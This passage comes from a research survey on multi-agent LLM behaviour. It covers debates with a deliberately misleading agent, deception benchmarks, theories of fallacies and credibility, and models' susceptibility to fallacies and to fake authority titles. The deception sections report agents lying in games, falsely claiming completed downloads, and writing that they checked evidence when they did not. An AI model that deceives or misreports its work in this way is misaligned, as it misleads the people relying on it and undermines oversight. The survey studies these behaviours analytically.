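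When Malenfant asked these models which action had the higher payoff, each answered correctly at least 99.7% of the time, so miscalculation does not explain their behavior. Their written explanations sometimes mentioned the model's own loss but gave priority to keeping the teammate from an unsafe choice. A model can therefore identify an incentive correctly without acting on it, and a model that is better at pursuing its assigned payoff can be a worse teammate.

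Fable 5 does not always act selflessly. When every agent in the game was a model making its own decisions and the fee was 0.10, Fable 5 looked up the danger only 27% of the time, and its teams never succeeded. Sol always looked it up, and its teams always succeeded, but raising the fee to 0.40 reduced Sol's rate to 4%. Opus 4.8 helped less often as its team grew, from 90% of the time with two agents to 15% with ten, whereas Sol still helped 96% of the time in a team of ten. A model's willingness to help can therefore depend on what it expects from the other agents and how many there are.

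### One misleading participant in a debate

In the debates between cooperating models described earlier, honest agents sometimes led one another into error. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse this becomes when one participant argues for a wrong answer on purpose. Three agents debated each question, with four rounds of revision. The researchers compared groups of three copies of one model with groups in which a different model, either honest or misleading, replaced one copy.

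The table shows how often the original model's remaining copies were right at the end.

| Original model and questions | Three honest copies | One honest newcomer | One misleading newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 42% | 71% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 75% | 81% | 75% |
| A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, school arithmetic | 40% | 44% | 33% |

An honest newcomer helped in all three settings, and helped greatly in the first. The Llama-3.1-70B agents had started at about 44%, so they gained nothing from debating without the newcomer. Nilayam and colleagues credit the diversity of the group, but the newcomer in the mathematics debates, gpt-oss-120b, is probably also much better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-70B. The experiment does not separate the effect of diversity from the effect of adding a stronger model.

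Replacing the honest newcomer with a misleading one cost the Llama-3.1-70B agents 49 points. About 29 of these were the lost benefit of honest help, and 20 were new damage. A designer who does not know whether a newcomer is honest can weigh the two. By final accuracy, adding the newcomer pays on average if the probability that it is misleading is below

gain / (gain + loss) = 29.3 / (29.3 + 20.0) ≈ 59%.

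The same calculation gives about 96% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for the small Llama model. Nilayam and colleagues report higher thresholds for Llama-3.1-70B (98%) and the small model (77%), but a lower one for GPT-4.1 (88%). Their thresholds are based on the share of changed answers that were wrong after the first exchange. For Llama-3.1-70B, that share was 89% among honest copies and 90% with the misleading newcomer, so it barely reflects the harm. But the agents changed their answers in 44% of cases with the misleading newcomer, compared with 12% among honest copies. The final accuracy figures include that damage, and they make the small model's position look much more precarious.

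Replacing one honest agent with a different honest model can also protect a group that contains a misleading member. Nilayam and colleagues looked at questions that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first, and counted how often at least one honest agent was wrong by the end. With three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B, this happened on 14% of the questions. It rose to 31% when one copy was misleading, and fell to 6% when gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two remaining honest copies. Part of that fall may be due to gpt-oss-120b keeping its own correct answers, since it was now one of the two honest agents. The replacement also helped GPT-4.1 on mathematics and science questions, though by less.

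In a smaller test with GPT-4.1, the quality of the misleading argument made no consistent difference. The misleading agent gave anything from a bare wrong answer to a long false derivation, and honest agents gave up correct answers at rates between 5% and 10%. This differs from the earlier finding that GPT-4o was easier to sway with specific wrong reasoning. However, errors in these mathematics problems were easy to check, and a better-hidden error might have done more harm.

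### What these designs can show about an agent's own inclination

The misleading debater's behaviour is almost no evidence of what that model would do by choice, because the researchers assigned it the task. The experiment tests how honest agents respond. Instructing a model to deceive is more informative when the model refuses, as GPT-5.5 did throughout KnownLieBench. A model that complies has shown that it can deceive and will do so when instructed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception may think it is playing a character and not intend to make anybody believe something false.

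Games such as Werewolf have a similar limitation. Lying is a legal and often necessary move, so a model that lies well may only be playing properly. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that even if a model can choose to deceive in pursuit of a given aim, this does not show that the aim originated in the model. In the Werewolf experiment, the researchers supplied both the role and the new goal. They kept everything else the same, so they could show how a changed goal affects an agent's behaviour. They could not show how often an agent would adopt such a goal unprompted.

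Experiments that give agents incentives come closer to testing whether they are inclined to deceive, because the agents choose their own methods. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) puts four agents in a game with four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that does not have to share it, and an agent that enters the fourth loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is dangerous. Nobody tells it to deceive, and it can reach the top score either by keeping quiet or by warning the others and negotiating for a room to itself. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of games overall, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

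That total uses a broad definition of deception. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent another agent into the dangerous room, while Opus 5 proposed that room to another agent in 90% of its games. When all the agents learned that one of them knew where the danger was, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. The informed agent had less to gain from silence because it could arouse suspicion.

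Permission to lie also affects how often agents deceive. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about shared resources announced each move before making it. Their moves differed from their announcements 44% of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65% of the time when the rules permitted it. Some of these differences may have been changes of plan rather than lies. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that permission also made bidding agents deceive more, without helping them win.

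*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how circumstances affect whether agents deceive, for instance by reporting that they had downloaded a file after a tool returned a message that the file did not exist. Each task had two versions, identical except that one added pressure, a reward, a gap in the checking or a conflict between aims. All nine models deceived more often in the versions with these additions, in every kind of task.

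Claude Sonnet 5 took part in three of these tests, and its rate of deception ranged from 2% to 79%.

| Test | Situation | How often Claude Sonnet 5 deceived |
|---|---|---|
| KnownLieBench | Incentive alone | 2% |
| KnownLieBench | Instruction to deceive | 37% |
| Four Bridges | Private knowledge, no instruction | 59% |
| DecepEval, using tools | Neutral, then with added conditions | 11%, then 36% |
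| DecepEval, coding | Neutral, then with added conditions | 22%, then 68% |
| DecepEval, long tasks | Neutral, then with added conditions | 53%, then 79% |

The tests count different things as deception, so the rows are not directly comparable. Even so, no single figure could represent this model's inclination to deceive. Rankings between models are just as unstable. On DecepEval's long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of cases under neutral conditions and Sonnet 5 in 53%, but under the added conditions Grok 4.5 deceived in nearly all cases.

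## When a move in an argument is a fallacy

An agent can mislead another without stating anything false, by presenting a weak argument that looks strong. Philosophers call such a move a *fallacy*, but they disagree about what makes it wrong. Suppose a third program, M, monitors the servers, and P tells C, "The disk is faulty. The monitoring agent says so." Under some theories P has committed a fallacy, under others P has made a reasonable point, and under others the answer depends on the kind of dialogue the agents are having.

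### Three accounts

In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin gave the usual definition of a fallacy as an argument that "seems to be valid but is not so". He also called the typical textbook chapter on fallacies "debased, worn-out and dogmatic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fallacies notes that the definition was less widely accepted than Hamblin suggested, and describes problems with every part of it.

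The definition excludes some fallacies, because they are valid. An arguer who begs the question, for example, assumes what they are supposed to prove. In the system of Parsons and colleagues, an agent that believes f can offer the argument ({f}, f), which meets every condition for an argument but is useless to anyone who doubts f. The definition also covers too much, because most good everyday arguments are invalid. If M has been right about the last forty disks, that is a good reason to believe it about this one, but M could still be wrong. What "seems" valid also depends on the hearer, so the same argument could be a fallacy for C but not for a sharper agent.

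Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst identify fallacies by rules of conduct instead of validity. Their ideal is a *critical discussion*, in which two parties identify their disagreement, agree on starting points and rules, exchange arguments and doubts, and decide who has prevailed. Violating any of its ten rules is a fallacy, even if the violation is not an argument. For example, threatening an opponent breaks the rule against preventing others from expressing their views, and refusing to defend a claim when asked breaks another.

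Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002) explain in *Fallacies As Derailments Of Strategic Maneuvering* why fallacies persuade. Arguers want to win as well as to be reasonable, so they stretch legitimate moves beyond the rules, and their hearers don't notice because they presume that everyone is following the rules. For example, a Scrabble player defends a word by pointing out that it is in the dictionary. If the players agreed beforehand to let that dictionary decide, the appeal is sound. If they agreed to count only words that everyone knows, it is a fallacy. If they made no agreement about which words count, the player has broken no rule, and the others can still discuss whether to accept the dictionary.

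Walton objected to judging every exchange by one ideal discussion. He defined a fallacy as a purported argument in a dialogue that seems correct but falls short of some standard of correctness and seriously obstructs the dialogue's goal. The standard varies with the type of dialogue. In 1995 he suggested that fallacies happen when an arguer shifts illicitly from one type to another. The builder who offered to give way on the girders in return for shallow foundations made such a shift, because he used a bargaining concession to settle a question of fact.

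But a shift is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fallacy. The builder's client also changed the type of dialogue by asking about the soil, and this helped the negotiation. An agent can commit a fallacy without a shift by generalising from two cases within an inquiry. Walton later explained fallacies using *argumentation schemes*, common patterns of reasoning that hold unless something defeats them. Each scheme comes with critical questions, such as whether the source in an appeal to an expert really is an expert. A bad answer defeats that use of the scheme but leaves the scheme itself intact. In *Defeasible reasoning and informal fallacies*, Walton (2011) therefore argues that some traditional fallacies are reasonable arguments when they form part of a properly conducted dialogue.

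### One sentence in three dialogues

P can say "the monitoring agent says so" in an inquiry into why the server failed, in a persuasion dialogue with a doubtful C, or in a negotiation over who pays for a new disk. Suppose that in the negotiation, P and C have agreed to let the report from M, the monitoring agent, determine who pays, because an inspection would cost more than the disk. The three accounts then lead to these verdicts.

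| Dialogue | Seems valid but is not | Breaks a rule of critical discussion | Falls short of what the dialogue requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Invalid, since M can be wrong; a fallacy if it seems conclusive | A fallacy only if the agents had ruled out relying on M, or if P refuses to defend M's reliability | A useful lead, but a fallacy if P uses it to end the inquiry with M's readings unexamined |
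| Persuasion | The same | The same | Reasonable until C asks a critical question that P cannot answer |
| Negotiation | The same | Sound, because of the agreement | Reasonable for settling the bill |

The traditional account gives the same verdict each time, and we need to know how the argument seems to C to reach that verdict. P could also avoid the charge of fallacy by adding the premise that M is never wrong. The argument would then be valid but have a false premise, and C would be no better off.

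The rule-based account is easier to build into a protocol because the agents' public record can include what they agreed to rely on. But agents can agree to rely on something unreliable. If P and C agreed to rely on M before anyone knew that reboots disrupt M's sensor, P's appeal to M follows the rules even though it supports the conclusion poorly.

Walton's idea of a shift best explains what goes wrong if P carries M's report of a faulty disk from the negotiation into the inquiry. The agents agreed to settle the bill on M's word, but nobody established that the disk was faulty. If P now repeats the report as a finding, it presents as evidence a claim that the agents accepted for convenience. Applying Walton's idea is difficult because somebody has to decide which dialogue the agents are in, and P can insist that they are still negotiating.

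Psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford call an argument fallacious when its evidence gives its claim a low probability, not because of its structure or setting. Suppose C thinks the disk is 50% likely to be faulty, and M reports a fault for 90% of faulty disks and 10% of sound ones. A fault report from M raises the probability to 90%. If a reboot makes M report a fault for 80% of sound disks instead of 10%, the same report raises it only to 53%. Unlike the other accounts, this one lets C work out how strongly to believe the claim, but it does not settle whether P may dismiss C's questions.

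### Woods's objection

Woods (2007), in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, argues that the traditional fallacies fail the traditional definition. He takes that definition to require an error that is attractive, universal and incorrigible, meaning that people everywhere commit it often and keep doing so after somebody corrects them. He considers eighteen standard fallacies, including appeals to authority, and argues roughly as follows:

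1. Reasoning is in error only relative to what the reasoner is trying to achieve.
2. Logicians criticise the eighteen for being invalid or inductively weak.
3. People seldom aim at validity or at the standards of experimental science, which are usually out of reach or inappropriate.
4. So the eighteen are hardly ever errors.

Some versions would be plain errors, such as concluding that a claim must be false because a liar made it. But Woods thinks hardly anyone reasons that way, since people usually conclude only that the claim is doubtful. He regards most of the eighteen as useful strategies for reasoners with limited resources.

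A defender of the traditional view can reply that an agent can also fail to achieve modest aims. If C only wants a diagnosis good enough to repair the server, it may still replace the wrong part because it trusted M after a reboot. Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, explains such errors by people's reliance on quick rules, such as "if it is an expert opinion, defer to it". These rules are often good. In one of his examples, doctors classify heart attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions about blood pressure, age and heart rate, and are more accurately guided by them than by some complex statistical methods. A fallacy occurs when the quick rule skips a condition that the full scheme requires. This account explains why fallacies are attractive but does not show that they are common, which Woods's definition also requires.

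Woods concedes that his argument does not apply to van Eemeren and Grootendorst, because they changed the definition of a fallacy, but he says they need to justify the change. A remark that makes an opponent walk out may ruin a dialogue without being a mistake in reasoning, and a gambler who expects tails after a run of heads is wrong even outside a dialogue. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser consider the traditional list of fallacies more or less arbitrary and want one rationale for all the rules. They find it in the goal of resolving a disagreement by testing the disputed claim. They could add that one of the ten rules requires logically strong arguments, so the gambler commits a fallacy if he uses his reasoning in a discussion.

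Walton can accept Woods's first step and use it to support his own view, since the type of dialogue helps determine what the participants are trying to achieve. "The monitoring agent says so" may then be an error in an inquiry that requires evidence, but not in a negotiation that doesn't. His definition also omits frequency. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "fallacy". Protocol designers need to know which moves to forbid, and people testing an agent need to know which bad arguments fool it.

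### The credibility function

Whether C should accept "the monitoring agent says so" depends partly on what M is like. In Hamblin's games a participant has no character or record, only a role as a maker of moves. Walton (1999), in *Ethotic arguments and fallacies*, gives each agent stable traits and a *credibility function*, which works in four steps:

1. Each agent enters the dialogue with some degree of credibility.
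2. The other agent makes an argument that bears on a relevant trait. Walton's list includes veracity, prudence, sincerity and openness to opposed arguments.
3. The dialogue shifts to a subdialogue that re-evaluates the argumentation, and the speaker's credibility may go up or down as a result.
4. The agents apply the new rating to the speaker's original argument, which becomes more or less plausible.

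*Rules Is Rules* (2014) makes a related distinction. Every argument includes a credibility rating for the speaker, but an argument about that credibility arises only when someone makes it an issue.

For example, suppose M starts with good credibility and reports that a disk is about to fail. C is ready to replace it, but P objects that M has raised three false alarms this month, each time claiming certainty. The objection concerns M's prudence rather than its veracity, because M reported what it had calculated. In the subdialogue, C checks the maintenance records and finds that two of the alarms were false, while the third disk failed a day later. M accepts the correction, so its openness is not in doubt. C lowers M's credibility from good to moderate. When the agents return to discussing the disk, M's argument is plausible enough to justify an hour of testing but not a new disk. If P had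 objected only that M was written in an old programming language, C could have ignored the objection, because it would not have concerned a relevant trait.

The subdialogue helps because C has records to check. If C could only ask M whether it was reliable, the answer would depend on the very credibility C was trying to check. Woods notes that people ask for such reassurance anyway, even from suspected liars, and suggests that they judge it by the speaker's face, voice and manner. Agents that exchange text have little of this evidence.

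It is tempting to put numbers on all this. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, report Walton's warning that it is a mistake to worry too much about exact values for credibility and plausibility. He meant the function as a rough guide to whether a speaker's standing is high enough for others to accept its arguments. They therefore reduce it to a switch:

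Accept(A) = LogicalStatus(A) × Ethos(X),

where Ethos(X) is 1 if speaker X is credible and 0 if not. A model in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) is more ambitious. It compares the speaker's reputation with a threshold set by the hearer, and the margin between them affects the strength of the argument.

In the example, lowering M from 0.82 to 0.57 would be falsely precise, because two false alarms don't determine those figures. The switch is too coarse to represent a fall from good to moderate, and that fall is why C tested the disk instead of replacing it. Numbers make more sense when they summarise a long record, such as the share of several hundred alarms that proved correct.

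### Arguments to check and testimony to trust

The switch also leads the hearer to reject everything a discredited speaker argues, including arguments the hearer could check without trusting the speaker. Suppose C no longer trusts M, and M sends the reboot argument with a link to the log and a page of the manual. C can read both and see that the conclusion follows. M's record gives C a reason to check carefully, but not to reject a conclusion that C has confirmed.

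If the log is lost and M simply reports that it saw the server reboot, the report is *testimony*, and C has to take it on trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the "Vulnerability problem", in which a hearer seems to have no ground for the belief beyond the speaker's word. Govier holds that whether a person deserves to be believed depends on their sincerity, honesty and reliability. If M lacks any of these, its report loses much of its value.

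Real arguments usually mix the two, because each side supplies some of its own premises. Woods imagines Sarah arguing that her friend Lou could not have been at dinner with another woman, since he had an appointment elsewhere. Harry replies that he saw them together. If Sarah trusts Harry, his report defeats her case, even though he offers it for that purpose. She can check how her own reasons fit together, but she can't check what Harry saw.

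An arguer's credibility can matter even when the argument is open to inspection. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) describes an experiment in which Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos showed students and research mathematicians an informal argument that the decimal expansion of π contains a run of a million sevens. Both groups rated it more persuasive when they knew it came from the prominent mathematician Tim Gowers, and the difference was significant for the researchers. One participant explained that a reputable mathematician would presumably have mentioned any contrary evidence.

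That is a sensible reason, because an informal argument can have true premises and still be defeated by something its author left out. C depended on P in the same way when it accepted the disk argument without knowing about the reboot. A hearer who has checked the premises of a conclusive argument doesn't need to trust the speaker, but when further information could overturn the argument, the hearer has to rely on the speaker to be forthcoming.

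### Testing language models with fallacies

Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, ran an early test, LOGICOM, on two models that are long out of date. A persuader argued with a debater about 200 claims on controversial topics, such as whether declawing cats should be illegal, for up to ten rounds. The persuader either used ordinary reasoning alone or had a helper that rewrote its messages to include fallacies. They ran each debate three times.

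| Debater | Convinced by ordinary reasoning | Convinced by fallacious reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 37% | 67% |

The paper's headline figures are that fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often, but these averages give increases of about 28% and 81%. To test whether any helper would have made the difference, the researchers also tried one that improved the persuader's logic. With GPT-4 as the debater, the persuader succeeded with the fallacious helper but not the logical one on 28% of claims, and the reverse happened on under 1%.

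These results are weak evidence about fallacies themselves. The claims had no agreed answers, so a debater that changed its mind had not necessarily made a mistake. The helper's instructions also listed "False information" among the fallacies it could use, so a debater that accepted an invented fact may have reasoned well from testimony it could not check.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used LoFa, a test based on 1,952 factual questions, to address the first problem. A model first had to answer a question correctly and keep that answer when the wrong one was stated without an argument. It then read up to three arguments for the wrong answer, all containing one of ten fallacies. The model's resistance score is the share of these cases in which it never switched to the wrong answer.

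The six models, tested in 2025, are also old. Resistance rose with size in the Llama 3.1 family, from about 60% to 70% and then 77%. GPT-4 scored about 84% and DeepSeek-V3 89%. The type of fallacy mattered much more for some models than for others.

| Fallacy | Llama-3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation (using a word in two senses) | 29% | 87% |
| Straw man (distorting the opposing view) | 57% | 85% |
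| False dilemma (offering only two options) | 74% | 91% |
| Hasty generalisation | 85% | 94% |
| Red herring (changing the subject) | 89% | 95% |
| Circular reasoning | 93% | 93% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to distraction and distortion than to flawed reasoning, but this pattern comes mainly from equivocation and straw man arguments. They classify red herrings as distraction, yet both models in the table resisted red herrings at least as well as hasty generalisations. Results for appeals to authority varied between sets of questions. GPT-4 resisted 39% of them on one set and 71% to 79% on the other three.

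Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its resistance to most of the fallacies by 7 to 13 points on the one set of questions where it was tried. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that thinking helps the target of persuasion.

LoFa does not solve the problem of invented facts. One of the models that prepared its arguments forged plausible evidence for the wrong answer, and the writers combined this with true facts and a fallacy. The earlier screening used only a bare claim, so a model that later gave in may have been swayed by the forged evidence or the length of the message rather than the fallacy. A better test would compare arguments with and without a fallacy, keeping the wrong answer and the invented facts the same and the length similar. LOGICOM did compare fallacious and ordinary arguments, but it had no correct answers.

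The resistance scores may also be too high. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, Cai (2026) argues that a model that remembers refusing a claim tends to keep refusing it for consistency, an effect Cai calls "Refusal Inertia". Cai therefore erases the target's memory between attempts but lets the attacker keep its own. In LoFa, a model had already answered correctly and been shown the false claim without an argument before it read its first fallacy, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from staying consistent with its earlier answer.

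## Appeals to authority between agents

When P tells C that the disk is faulty because M, the monitoring agent, says so, C usually can't repeat M's analysis, so it has to decide how much to trust M's report. Most theorists now accept that many such appeals to authority are reasonable, though logic textbooks long treated them as a fallacy, *ad verecundiam*.

### The scheme and its critical questions

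Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives the argument from expert opinion two premises and a conclusion:

- Source E is an expert in a subject domain that contains the claim A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore, A is true.

In an earlier version, the conclusion was only that A may plausibly be taken to be true, which is closer to how Walton wants people to use the scheme. The scheme comes with six critical questions. The table applies them to M and adds a check that C could make.

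| Question | What can go wrong | How C can check |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is M as an expert? | M is not an expert, or not the agent it appears to be | Verify M's identity, then compare its past diagnoses with what technicians found |
| Field: is M an expert in the right field? | M's expertise lies elsewhere | Count only its diagnoses of this kind of disk, not its network alerts |
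| Opinion: what did M assert that implies the claim? | M never said it, or said something weaker | Read M's own message instead of P's summary |
| Trustworthiness: is M personally reliable? | M is biased, dishonest or careless | Find out who runs M and who profits from its verdicts |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | They disagree | Ask a second agent that runs on a different model and has read the disk for itself |
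| Backup evidence: does M's assertion rest on evidence? | M has none | Ask for the readings, and confirm that M had access to the disk |

A question can put the burden of proof on either side. In Carneades, a program for evaluating arguments that Walton uses, P's argument fails if C asks for M's evidence and P supplies none. If C asks whether M is trustworthy or whether other experts disagree, P can deny that there is a problem, and the argument stands until C produces evidence of one. That default suits a hospital, where somebody has already checked the doctors' qualifications, but it is risky for a program that receives messages from strangers, because C may have no access to the record that would expose a bad source.

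*TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing agents' reasoning, measures the proportion of applicable critical questions that have answers. This shows whether anybody asked the questions, but the proportion can mislead. Five good answers out of six would look thorough even if the sixth answer showed that M had never examined the disk.

An auditor may also want to know whether C made the checks at all. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) distinguishes an agent that accepts a finding because a radiologist reported it from one that accepts it because the X-ray shows what the radiologist described. The agent's written reasons can help the auditor tell the two apart, although a model can easily write that it checked the image when it did not.

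### From weak appeal to fallacy

If M knows nothing about disks, P's argument has a false premise, but P may have made an honest mistake. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) contrasts two accounts of the fallacy. Walton focuses on what makes an expert's claim unreliable, while van Eemeren and Grootendorst focus on how an arguer uses the appeal. Any of the six failures in the table can make the appeal unreliable, but an arguer can misuse even a sound expert opinion by treating it as the end of the discussion.

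Walton, too, considers it fallacious to treat an expert as infallible or to use people's deference to stop them from asking questions. Walton and Koszowy (2014), in *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy*, trace this idea to John Locke, who observed that people think it immodest to question someone of established standing. (*Verecundia* means modesty.) They suggest that the fallacy often depends on confusing two kinds of authority. An *epistemic* authority has knowledge, while an *administrative* authority has the power to decide. A doctor exercises the first kind when recommending a drug and the second when revoking an elderly patient's driving licence. Official decisions seem less open to question, so an arguer can protect an expert opinion from criticism by presenting it as a ruling.

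This confusion is easy to make with software agents. If M has permission to take servers offline, C may have to comply when M does so, but the permission isn't evidence that the disk is faulty. Titles such as "supervisor" or "lead agent" likewise describe an agent's position, not its knowledge.

The way an authority runs a discussion can also suppress objections. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) simulated clinical decisions by a chair and several deputies. When an autocratic chair had explicit rules of behaviour, the deputies raised 2.4 fewer objections per run than under a neutral chair. When the chair had only autocratic character traits, they raised 0.4 fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

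### When deference is rational

*Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* points out that every version of the scheme assumes an expert's judgement is at least some evidence for a claim. Probability theory can measure how strong that evidence is.

Suppose C has studied the server's log and thinks there is a 20% chance that the disk is faulty, which is odds of 1 to 4. A diagnostic agent then reports a fault. C has verified the agent's identity and knows that the agent reports a fault for 95% of faulty disks and 5% of sound ones. The report is therefore 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely if the disk is faulty as if it is sound. Multiplying the odds by 19 gives 19 to 4, or a probability of about 83%. C should change its mind, even though it hasn't seen the agent's reasoning.

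Now suppose the same report comes from an unknown sender with the label "disk expert". C thinks there is a 10% chance that the label is genuine. If it isn't, C expects the sender to report a fault half the time, whatever the state of the disk. Then

P(report | faulty) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.545,

P(report | sound) = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.455.

The report is only about 1.2 times as likely if the disk is faulty as if it is sound, so the probability of a fault rises from 20% to 23%. C should consider a fault more likely than not only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the label is genuine. If C suspects that a false expert would be a disk seller who always reports faults, the probability stays below 22%.

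The calculation also assumes that the report gives C new information. If the diagnostic agent relied on the log that C has already studied, multiplying by 19 counts the log twice.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects that even genuine experts provide little support, because in many studies they do only slightly better than chance. If an expert were right 55% of the time, its report would raise the probability of C from 20% to about 23%, much the same as the unverified label. Walton replies that Mizrahi reduces the scheme to "an expert says so, therefore it is true" and ignores its other premises. But asking more questions does not make a poor expert accurate, so whether Mizrahi is right about a particular expert depends on that expert's record. That record is often easier to obtain for a program that has made several hundred diagnoses than for a human adviser.

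### Nine titles in a 12-turn discussion

In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a title alone changes how language models influence each other. They used ChatEval, a system in which models discuss which of two texts is better. They chose this task because it seldom has a clearly correct answer that would lead both agents to the same conclusion regardless of their titles.

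One agent had the title "General Public". The other had one of nine titles representing three kinds of power:

- formal position: Judge, Foreman or Management
- respect: Supervisor, Leader or Mentor
- expertise: Specialist, Expert or Attorney.

The rest of the instructions stayed the same. The agents alternated for 12 turns, with the ordinary agent speaking first. Both ran on either GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1, which are now old. The researchers compared the authority's preference at turn 2 with the ordinary agent's preference at four points. The table shows how often the two matched, averaged over the nine titles.

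| Model and collection of texts | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 67% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 47% | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 82% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 89% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Nearly all the changes in position happened by turn 4, when the authority had spoken twice. Choi and colleagues conclude that the ordinary agents gave way more than they sought to conform, while the authorities kept their positions.

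Two agents may converge through discussion even when neither is an authority, so the researchers also ran discussions between two ordinary agents. They then changed only the second agent's title, leaving the discussion text the same, and asked for the preferences again. The table shows agreement at turns 1 and 4. The figures for authorities are averages over eight titles for GPT-4o and nine for DeepSeek R1.

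| Model and collection of texts | Second agent also ordinary | Second agent labelled as an authority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 91% → 99% | 66% → 71% |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 72% → 75% | 53% → 63% |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 94% → 99% | 84% → 98% |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 87% → 92% | 88% → 97% |

Agreement rose in all four settings even without an authority. With an authority, it rose 4 to 9 points more in three of them. Some of that extra convergence may have occurred because the agents started further apart and had more room to move. The controls therefore show that titles make a difference, but do not fully distinguish deference from ordinary convergence.

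The evidence that authorities held their positions is also limited. It comes mainly from the low agreement at turn 1, which suggests that the first speaker swayed an authority less than it swayed an ordinary agent. DeepSeek R1 did not show this pattern on Topical-Chat. With GPT-4o, part of the gap came from ties, because authorities often gave both texts the same score. Without those ties, initial agreement on FairEval was between 82% and 92%, close to the 91% for two ordinary agents. More importantly, the researchers recorded the authority's preference only at turn 2, so they could not see whether that preference later changed.

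Choi and colleagues also report that expertise and respect had more influence than formal position. Their free discussions support this for GPT-4o. With DeepSeek R1, agreement rose about as much for formal titles as for expert ones, and slightly more for formal titles on Topical-Chat.

### One sentence about experience

Authority had a much larger effect in a clinical test by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Five agents handled a patient's case in sequence:

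1. The first added risk scores to the patient's record.
2. The second applied clinical guidelines and recommended Plan A, the correct treatment.
3. The third, a senior clinician whom the researchers had instructed to distrust "paper data", recommended the wrong treatment, Plan B.
4. The fourth checked for allergies, dosing errors and other serious hazards.
5. The fifth wrote the final plan.

The pipeline chose Plan B in none of ten runs when the instructions to the last two agents did not present the clinician as an authority. In the other condition, their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, and the pipeline chose Plan B in all ten runs, despite an added warning that authorities may be wrong.

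Chance cannot plausibly explain a change from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10, but twenty runs of one pipeline cannot show how often other pipelines would fail this way. The clinician was also wrong every time, so the test measures the harm of deferring to a bad expert but not the benefit of deferring to a good one. Experience is normally some evidence of competence, but the final agent was wrong to let it outweigh a specific recommendation based on the guidelines.

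### Endorsements from students and professionals

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested both good and bad endorsements. They gave 11 open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. A line after each question stated, without giving reasons, that a person at one of four levels of expertise thought a certain answer was right. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions, on which it scored 54.3% without an endorsement.

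| Who endorsed the answer | Change in accuracy if the endorsed answer was right | Change if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The physician had by far the largest influence on the model, whether right or wrong. When the physician was wrong, the model also became more confident in its answers. The model did worse when a student endorsed the correct answer, as if a student's opinion were a reason to choose a different one.

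This degree of deference to the physician is not necessarily unreasonable. If p is the share of questions on which the physician is right, the endorsement improves the model's accuracy on average when

38.1p > 35.6(1 − p),

or when p is above about 48%. A real physician would probably clear that bar on medical exam questions. The danger is that the model had only a title to go on, and anybody can type a title.

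Mammen and colleagues report that models trained to reason were about as susceptible as the others. This is weak evidence, because they read each model's answer directly from the probabilities it assigned to the options and did not let it write out its reasoning first. This may also have distorted the scores without endorsements. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, scored 18 points higher on the medical questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than when there was no endorsement. Comparisons between levels of expertise are more reliable, since those prompts differed only in the endorser's title.

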